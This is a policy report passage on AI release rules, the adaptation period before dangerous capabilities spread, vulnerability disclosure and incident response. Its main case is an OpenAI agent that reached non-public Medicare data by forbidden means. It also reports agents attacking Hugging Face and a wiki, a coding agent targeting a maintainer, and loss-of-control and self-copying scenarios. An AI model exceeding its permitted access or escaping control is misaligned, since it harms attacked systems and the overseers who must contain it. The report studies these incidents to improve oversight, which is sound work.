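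Anthropic's proposal gives the agency little power to act on the test result before the model is released. The company would publish the result on release, in a system card, a document describing the model. The agency could act against models that are dangerous "as deployed", so the test result alone would not justify blocking an unreleased one. The agency could block it if the company had an earlier violation to correct, such as an overdue report. Otherwise it would have to wait for the release and then seek restrictions.

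Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI itself would probably find the capability and advise the company to wait. The company could publish that advice, explain why it disagreed and release the model the same day.

None of the American regimes in the table provides both early notice and a power to stop the release, and the EU has both only if somebody informs it in time. Congress could close the gap by requiring a company to report such a result within, say, three days and then withhold the model from release for two weeks while officials check it. The officials would also need authority to extend that period, because otherwise the company could release the model as soon as the two weeks ended.

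### When a rival releases first

Suppose the company waits, and on the fifth day a competitor releases a model with the same ability. Attackers can use the competitor's model, so the delay now protects far fewer people, while the first company loses customers every day. Its managers will want to release too, and they will be less willing to wait next time.

This can happen even if most companies are careful. If six companies each have an 80% chance of keeping a voluntary promise to wait, and decide independently, the chance that all six keep it is 26% (0.8^6). In practice they watch one another, so one company's release makes others more likely to follow.

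Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause is the best evidence that competition has this effect. The company cited its competitors, though it could have had other motives. Still, it had promoted such commitments more than most companies, so its retreat gives reason to doubt that voluntary promises to pause will hold. The arrival of GPT-5.5 within weeks of Mythos Preview also showed how little time one company can gain by waiting.

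Companies could try to solve the problem by agreeing to wait together, but competition law may prohibit such an agreement. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that AI companies want exemptions so that they can agree on limits to development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the president's AI task force, doubts their sincerity. His suspicion is understandable, because a pact between the leading companies could protect their profits as easily as the public. If the government set the limit itself, it would not need to trust the companies' motives.

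A binding rule restrains every competitor the government can reach. EU rules also cover foreign companies that sell in Europe, and OpenAI wants US agencies to refuse any advanced model, foreign or domestic, that has not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Neither measure stops a foreign developer from posting model weights online for anyone to download.

A rule should therefore specify what happens when a rival reaches the threshold first. If officials test the rival's model and find that it has the same ability, they could shorten the delay but keep the requirements for safeguards and security. Without these requirements, attackers could choose between two poorly protected products. Testing the rival's model matters because a company that is losing customers has an incentive to exaggerate what the rival's model can do.

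## Protecting society before a capability spreads

A delayed release protects people only until somebody publishes a comparable model that anyone can download. The adaptation period is the time between when a model first reaches a dangerous capability and when many people can use that capability. A government can use that time to get software fixed, screen DNA orders or rehearse its response to a power cut, so that the capability does less harm once criminals have it.

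### Why restrictions wear out

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. But she thinks restrictions get harder to maintain every year, because the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly, even as the best models cost more and more to train.

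A rule for the most advanced models can focus on a few enormous data centres, but a rule against a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, has to cover more people each year as the computing power needed for that ability falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

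Toner would delay the spread of a capability for a limited time and use that time to build defences. Critics of strict controls, including the Knight First Amendment Institute in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, would rely on resilience instead of restrictions. Toner wants both restrictions and resilience, and sees two ways to get more time. Developers can keep their best models private for longer, and evaluators can forecast a capability before it arrives, for example with uplift trials.

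Toner acknowledges that this might not work if several threats arrive at once, or if somebody finds a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She is less hopeful about loss of control, because societies have long experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines more capable than people.

### How long the period lasts

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. An attack that needs $100,000 of computing today would need $1,000 of computing in about 22 months at Epoch's rate, or about 34 months if costs fell fivefold a year.

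Price gives much less protection against hacking, because the computing is already cheap. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on its simulated company network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the downloadable GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Developers' control over who may use the best models, and for what, holds attackers back more than price does. That control ends when a comparable model becomes downloadable, so for cyber attacks, the lag of open-weight models behind the best models is a better guide than price to when a capability will spread.

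| Measurement | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| UK AISI hacking tests, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI hacking tests, two leading models in 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI cyber index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the general figure from Epoch AI's comparison of overall capability. Public tests may make open models look better than they are. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that they lag by 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones. UK AISI's estimate probably makes open models look worse than they are because of weak elicitation.

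Claude Mythos Preview first finished the simulated network in April. Kimi K3 finished it in July, though it was less reliable, and its developer planned to publish the weights at the end of that month. On that schedule, the weights of a model with this specific ability would be public just under four months after Claude Mythos Preview first showed it.

A government should treat the open-weight lag as the longest period it can count on, because attackers may get the capability sooner by stealing a private model, getting past its safeguards or buying access from an illegal reseller. People who can't afford the hardware to run the largest open models will have to wait longer, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that models small enough for a home graphics card trail the best by a year or less.

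### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide how to use the time before a capability spreads. It divides the path from a capability to its effects on society into five stages: development, spread, harmful use, initial harm and wider impact. Company safeguards and release rules act on the early stages. Adaptation assumes the capability will spread and aims to reduce the harmful use and damage that follow.

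| Step | Aim | Cyber attack on a power grid | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make harmful use harder or riskier | Prosecute attackers across borders, detect intruders early | Screen DNA orders |
| Defend | Stop the use from causing the initial harm | Find and fix software flaws, share warnings | Stockpile masks and other protective equipment |
| Remedy | Limit the damage that follows | Provide backup power, rehearse restarting the grid | Produce vaccines and treatments quickly |

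The cyber examples come from Bernardi and colleagues, and the disease column applies their scheme to measures that Toner suggests. Planning all three steps is useful because each can fail. For example, a utility that misses a software flaw may still be able to restart the grid within hours if its staff have practised.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. Carrying them out can be slow, and they point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. But governments can start early, as two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, did when they invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. Bernardi and colleagues don't rank the measures or estimate their costs, so a government still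 has to choose between options such as backup generators and better intrusion detection.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A software flaw stops being dangerous only after somebody finds it, confirms it is real, writes a fix and gets users to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws more than the other steps. On one academic benchmark, models found under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

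To coordinate this work, Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, twelve days after the deadline. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists the Treasury, the civilian cyber security agency CISA and the Defense Department as in charge. Companies take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws from many industries, coordinates checks on them and decides which flaws need fixing first. It is also meant to reduce duplicate scanning, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. In August, CISA and the Treasury added software to screen and organise the reports, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

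The order also tries to give defenders a head start. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Companies run their own programmes too. Since 7 April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has let selected partners use Mythos to search critical software for bugs. By October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing with another programme and set three levels of access, according to Todd (2026) in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

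Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software shows how far repairs have fallen behind. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November, the ledger contained 37,966 findings and listed 217 of them as fixed. Comparing those totals makes repairs look slower than they are, because maintainers, the people who look after the software, can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. The number of reported flaws is a more useful baseline. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), which covered the review, Anthropic had reported a further 4,866 flaws to maintainers, so about 4% of all reported flaws had a recorded fix.

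EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later, better count of 629 confirmed fixes out of 5,087 flaws at the end of November. The next table shows these counts as rates.

| Period in 2026 | Recorded fixes | Fixes per 30 days | Time to clear the remaining reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September to 2 November | 15 | 8 | About 50 years |
| 7 April to 2 November | 217 | 31 | 13 years |
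| 7 April to 30 November | 629 | 80 | Just under 5 years |

The 50-year figure reflects how the ledger is kept more than how fast flaws are fixed, since Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source projects, while partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix their own products. The real repair rate is therefore higher than any in the table, but nobody outside these companies can tell by how much.

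Given these rates, the 30-day access period in the US order is short. It also covers only the government's access. The order sets no minimum time between the trusted partners' access and public release, so a developer could comply fully and leave a hospital a few days to prepare. Even if maintainers had all 30 days, they would fix about 80 flaws at the fastest recorded rate. With the additional 4–7 months before open models catch up, they would fix a total of 400 to 640 of the more than 4,000 flaws waiting to be fixed.

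More scanning would lengthen the queue of findings awaiting review. By October Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. Its new scanning service sends findings straight to projects that sign up, leaving their maintainers to check them. Of 34 published reports on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, curl's maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. One project is a small sample, but rejecting false reports leaves volunteers less time for real ones.

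Waiting to publish a flaw is risky too, because other people's models can find it. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in eight weeks. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives rediscovery as a reason to publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, starting in January 2027. The company will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Attacks on those systems could do the most damage, and the adaptation period will not be any longer for them.

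Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, built working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Fixes therefore have to reach users quickly, and counting only the fixes written overstates how well users are protected.

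However, defenders don't need to fix every flaw. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. Perhaps most were never very useful to attackers, or perhaps early disclosure worked. Either way, Gold Eagle could do a lot of good by helping maintainers with the few hundred flaws that matter most, so its success will depend more on how well it ranks reports than on how many it receives.

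### Attackers with cheap models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers connect software built for authorised security testing to "cheap, capable open models" or to model access bought from illegal resellers. The resulting agents search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

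Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's annual review had found that exploitation had not risen to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both accounts can be true if attackers mostly use old weaknesses. The November post says none of the weaknesses were new, and gives forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs as examples. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

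Governments should pay for help with basic security. A clearinghouse for new flaws does little for a council that has left an old password in public view. Basic security help would protect the council against today's attackers and make it less exposed to better models later. Small organisations will need that help most. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. It also reports that the platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Cheap models therefore help defenders who have the staff to use them.

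The next adaptation period may already have started. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two models had solved UK AISI's hardest hacking simulation, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If the recent lag holds, downloadable models could match that result between April and July 2027.

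### Biological defences take longer

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can immunize a population that quickly. Regulators first approved COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that speed depended on years of earlier research.

Toner suggests four kinds of preparation:

- DNA-order screening: companies that make DNA check requests for dangerous sequences and verify their customers.
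- Detection: health services build the laboratories and monitoring systems to notice an outbreak sooner.
- Vaccines and treatments: researchers develop ones that work against many pathogens, and manufacturers prepare to expand production.
- Protective equipment: governments stockpile it for rapid distribution.

Screening is probably the quickest measure to introduce, but it needs wide cooperation because one supplier that doesn't screen can undo much of the benefit. The other measures need factories, trained staff and steady budgets. Toner presents her list as a sketch by a non-specialist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

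The preparation period for biology began some time ago. In early 2025 OpenAI judged that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that work on defences should start at once. UK AISI warns that its hacking measurements do not apply to other abilities, so it is uncertain how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models in biology. If the lag is about four months, as it is on Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models may already offer the level of help that worried OpenAI in 2025.

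### How early a threshold must come

The adaptation period and the time needed to build a defence together determine when a government has to start:

Warning needed before the first dangerous model = time to build the defence − adaptation period

The building times in this table are assumptions. The adaptation period is the 4–7 months that UK AISI measured for hacking. The last row also uses this range because no figure for biology was available.

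| Defence | Assumed time to build | When work must start |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes for well-maintained software | 1 month | Up to 3–6 months after the first dangerous model |
| Replacement of vulnerable equipment at utilities | 18 months | 11–14 months before it |
| Vaccine factories and disease monitoring | 5 years | More than 4 years before it |

A capability threshold can still give utilities enough notice if officials set it low. If the danger again begins with attacks that take an expert eight hours, then at UK AISI's estimated rate of progress, a model 11–14 months earlier would manage tasks that take an expert about 60 to 95 minutes. Work on the equipment should start at that point. Officials should plan around the 60-minute figure, since the lag has been shrinking and a stolen model could end the adaptation period on its first day.

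Governments could begin defensive spending at a much lower capability threshold than the one for delaying a release. Most models that crossed the lower threshold would be harmless, so crossing it would be a poor reason to hold back a product. Starting to replace old equipment would still make sense, because attackers already exploit it.

No test will give governments four years' notice of a biological capability, so they have to fund vaccines, detection and screening as standing programmes, without waiting for a model to cross a biological threshold. When a model does cross one, governments can still take faster measures, such as tightening access to the model or distributing stockpiled equipment.

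## Detecting incidents and responding to them

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government found out in September. The agent did little damage, but the case is useful because documents later tabled in parliament show how long each part of the response took.

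In an AI emergency, a government has to detect the incident, classify it, put an agency in charge, contain the harm, inform the public, restore the affected systems and review what happened. Each stage depends on legal powers and personal contacts that officials would struggle to arrange during a crisis. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early assessment of the US government's readiness. It considers three scenarios, in which a model escapes human control, a foreign power steals model weights, and users get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, covers only loss of control. The table builds on both papers' recommendations.

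| Stage | Powers to settle beforehand | Contacts to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A duty on developers to report, and a right to place inspectors inside companies | A hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency |
| Classification | Authority to declare an emergency before anyone has confirmed harm | Technical experts on call at night |
| Lead agency | A named office that can give other departments tasks | A duty officer in each department |
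| Containment | Power to make a developer suspend a model and a cloud company cut off its computing | Staff at both companies who can carry out the order |
| Public information | Authority to speak while facts are still missing | Press offices of the company and the affected agency |
| Recovery | Money and authority to restore services | Owners of the damaged systems |
| Review | Access to company records, with limits on their later use | Investigators who played no part in the response |

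### Three months from break-in to notice

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then got into the portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept any access.

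| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
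| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator know | 92 |
| 24 September | The news is public | 97 |

OpenAI took 54 of the first 92 days after the break-in to notice it, and 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The remaining nine days of delay were within the Australian government. Better government procedures could therefore have saved at most nine days, though that could matter a great deal in a worse incident.

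The delay left the portal exposed even though the agent had finished its work on the first morning. The flaw was still there on 15 September, so for 88 days a criminal could have found the same way in. Services Australia could have fixed it in August if OpenAI had told the agency then.

### Noticing an incident

OpenAI has been slow to notice other break-ins too. Fortune reports that the company learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Downloadable models are even harder to monitor because people can change them and run them where developers can't see.

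*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes seven warning signs for monitors to look for, including covert pursuit of the wrong goals, manipulation of vulnerable people and systematic deception. These signs fit a model that is working against its developer, but the Medicare agent seems to have been doing its assigned research by forbidden means. An alarm for unusual connections to outside networks would probably have caught it sooner.

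Wasil and colleagues proposed that the US government gather its own information through regular interviews with AI company employees, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI threats, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. In their loss-of-control scenario, a model makes AI research ten times faster, and some employees become alarmed but don't know whom in government to call.

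Of these, inspectors would have helped most in the Medicare case, because an inspector with access to OpenAI's security records could have seen the August entry. Interviews depend on the company's willingness to answer. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune reports that one of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

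### Deciding what counts as an emergency

Once a report arrives, someone has to decide how serious the incident is, but Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term "loss of control" appears in California's SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and company policies without a shared, usable meaning.

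Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a set of criteria and tried them on real cases. Their aim was to identify incidents that need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing rule exclude it, for instance because it is military? |
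| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the company, or did the developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require countries to work together? |
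| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that others share? |

An incident goes straight to "escalate" if it meets the third criterion, whether or not anyone has been hurt, or if it causes severe harm and spreads across borders. Near misses and less severe cross-border incidents lead to an "alert", which means sharing information or offering help. The assessor discards the rest.

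The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Met an immediate trigger |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss with little actual harm |
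| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
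| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence paid for a campaign of AI-written fake news | Escalate | Shared pattern, cross-border spread and lasting harm |
| A Russian-linked network of websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Shared pattern, cross-border spread and lasting harm |

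The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had an identifiable role. The results for Grok and for psychological harm are less reliable. In the paper, both cases reach the severity threshold once the assessor groups many small harms, though it acknowledges that neither reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's definitions. The two Russian cases also overlap because both draw on the same entry in a public incident database. The researchers chose the incidents and scored them against their own criteria, so the exercise is better for finding gaps than for estimating how often the criteria would be right.

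"Discard" also means only that no international response is needed. A national agency should still want to know about the school shooting case, because the company had a warning it didn't use, and a domestic reporting rule could fix that kind of failure.

Gomez and colleagues then used the difficult cases to find four faults in the way existing laws define an incident.

Many triggers require confirmed harm. SB 53, like New York's act, covers a theft of model weights only if harm follows. The developer can see that the weights were stolen but usually cannot see what the thief does with them. By the time anybody confirms harm, it may be too late to contain it. The researchers found only one SB 53 trigger that does not require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

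Laws also apply to each incident separately. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour. An assessor might rate each image at 2 or 3 on the severity scale and escalate none of them, although together they amount to severe harm. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for combining incidents.

Some thresholds are hard to apply. The EU's definition of an incident includes infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but to apply it, a developer would have to work out which obligations matter and what an infringement looks like in its data. California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, are easy to apply but leave out much harm. For example, a breach that exposed 10,000 users and caused documented distress would fall well below them.

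The laws are written for events with a beginning and an end, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An alert for this kind of harm would be triggered either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and escalating when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud. For example, if officials tolerated a rise of one-fifth, they would act when the rate reached 0.084%, or about 100,000 more people. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, and then measure it continuously.

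Older fields have good answers to the first two faults. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to group computer incidents that share a root cause. If one faulty program causes 30 outages that each cost a bank €4,000, the bank must count them together, and the total of €120,000 exceeds one of the rules' thresholds, €100,000.

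The WHO's list suits rare events that could quickly become catastrophes, such as a model copying itself to outside servers. Like any threshold, it covers only dangers that somebody foresaw. Grouping incidents can reveal a danger that nobody listed, but only if an office receives reports of incidents that look minor on their own. AI needs both a short list of events that require urgent notice and a low reporting threshold for everything that officials want to group. The office would also need reports from several developers, since one company cannot know that its rivals' models are failing in the same way.

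How the Medicare breach would be handled depends on the definition of loss of developer control. If the definition covers an agent that hacks a foreign government, the breach meets the third criterion and goes directly to escalation. Otherwise, the case would probably end as an alert, because the harm was too slight to justify escalation on its own. Grouped with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, the breach would look much more like part of a pattern at one company.

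### Which rule would have required earlier notice?

Assume that OpenAI first knew of the Medicare breach on 12 August, and that each deadline started then.

| Existing rule | Latest date for a report | Why it would not have helped Australia |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, serious cyber breach (5 days) | 17 August | The report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the rule may not cover this breach |
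| EU AI Act, serious incident (15 days) | 27 August | The definition generally requires serious harm |
| California's SB 53 (15 days) | 27 August | The harm was too small, and the report goes to California |
| New York's RAISE Act (72 hours) | 15 August | It does not apply until January 2027 |
| Australian law on critical infrastructure (12 or 72 hours) | None | The duty falls on the owner of the attacked system, which did not know |
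| Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 (72 hours) | None | The deadline concerns ransom payments, and nobody paid one |

No rule in force clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia earlier. The EU's rules came closest, but their deadlines do not require a company to warn a victim outside Europe. According to Fortune, the European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it a report about agents that hijacked a German wiki, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived.

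Under Australian law, reporting a cyberattack depends on the victim noticing it. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25* describes a system in which businesses must report ransom payments and may volunteer other information to the National Cyber Security Coordinator. When an AI agent carries out the attack, the agent's developer may be the only party that knows about it.

The government wants to change this. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), recommends considering mandatory reporting, with a deadline, of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that ministers accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November and plan to introduce a bill in 2027. Prime Minister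 Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed law.

A 72-hour rule would have brought the news 26 days sooner, in mid-August, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. To do that, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run and to check regularly for past incidents. One obligation Australia is considering, to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, could be written to include both requirements.

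### Taking charge and containing the harm

Australia's Cyber Security Act had already given the National Cyber Security Coordinator a formal role in coordinating responses to significant incidents (HSF Kramer, 2024). But the Coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email, because nobody lower down had passed the news on.

Services Australia handled the email like any other tip-off. Its staff checked the claim, confirmed the flaw and began closing it. That approach is sensible when most tip-offs come from strangers and many are wrong, but a leading AI company's admission that its own model broke in is important even before anyone has checked the details. PM&C's review concluded that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for new kinds of incident. Officials were unsure whether this incident was of a new kind, so they did not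 consider its wider implications early on.

Governments could fix part of this by requiring any report that an AI system has acted outside its developer's control to reach the lead agency within an hour, while technical staff continue to check it. A false alarm would take up only minutes of the lead agency's time. Wasil and colleagues wanted a dedicated US unit to forecast dangerous capabilities in quiet times and alert national security advisers in an emergency. They also wanted a clear division of responsibilities, because an AI crisis could involve several departments.

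During containment, a government's main job is to make sure the developer, any cloud company involved and the owner of the attacked system all do their part, even if the cost makes them hesitate.

As a last resort, Australian ministers can direct the owners of critical infrastructure, and the country's signals intelligence agency can step in if an owner is unwilling or unable to respond. These powers were designed for attacks on Australian systems and would not let ministers switch off a model in an American data centre.

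Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and other ordinary defences may not be enough against a loss of control, and that containment could fail if a model gains significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommend preparing fast, flexible measures. Because essential services may depend on a model, officials should also agree in advance who may order its suspension, how long the suspension can last without review, and which essential users need a replacement. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people, a modest precedent for switching off one function while leaving the rest of a service running.

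### Telling the public, recovering and learning

By 15 September, staff in Canberra were working to fix the flaw. The public heard about it nine days later. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. The company and the government could have avoided this with a standing agreement on which of them would announce a breach first and how much notice the other would get.

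An early statement has to leave room for correction. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage". This wording was good because it answered the question people cared about most without promising that the answer wouldn't change. If a flaw is still unfixed, officials also have reason to delay giving technical details, though they can disclose the incident itself.

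Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four steps: containing the incident, regaining control, restoring the technical systems and restoring society to its earlier state. At Services Australia, technical recovery meant closing the flaw and checking what the agent had changed, which included a small test file it had created. The unpublished data had already left the agency's systems. Rebuilding trust has taken longer. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and the response. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that a senior executive apologised again to a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal safeguards.

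The rapid review called OpenAI's notice inadequate and criticised the government's own information sharing. However, the agencies that took part included Services Australia and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, whose actions it was examining. The 2024 reforms provided for a Cyber Incident Review Board to study some incidents afterwards, and a body of that kind would be better placed to judge the agencies involved.

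Australia is also considering two measures that could work against each other. One would protect companies that report incidents and near misses, much as existing law limits what officials may do with information given to the Coordinator. The other would make it a criminal offence for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. But engineers who fear prosecution may keep fewer records, and the Medicare breach became known only because OpenAI searched its own records.

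Aviation has dealt with this problem by investigating near misses without assigning blame. Australia could do something similar by barring prosecutors from using the contents of an incident report that a company files promptly, though they could still build a case from other evidence. It could also punish companies that conceal an incident or ignore a known danger.

### China's four phases

China is extending its general emergency system to AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, which officials have used for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics. In February 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidance issued that September applies the phases to generative AI services and defines ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

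*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting capability thresholds into this system, mainly in the first two phases.

| Phase | Aim | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make emergencies less likely and plan the response | Developers set capability thresholds and commit to safeguards for each |
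| Monitoring and early warning | Detect an emergency as soon as possible | Developers test models against the thresholds, and cloud companies look for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Contain the emergency and limit harm | Developers fix the problem, suspend or restrict the model and report to regulators |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Improve the response | Developers investigate without blame, update their safeguards and rehearse past incidents |

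Suppose tests show that a model is close to being able to copy itself to outside servers. Under this plan, the developer would tighten security, and regulators would ask cloud companies to watch for copies. If a copy appeared, the third phase would begin. It is useful to start preparations when a model crosses a threshold but reserve the emergency response for an actual incident, because people would soon ignore a government that declared an emergency at every new threshold.

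The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a Chinese model for the thresholds in July 2025. Their voluntary framework sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain a framework of this kind.

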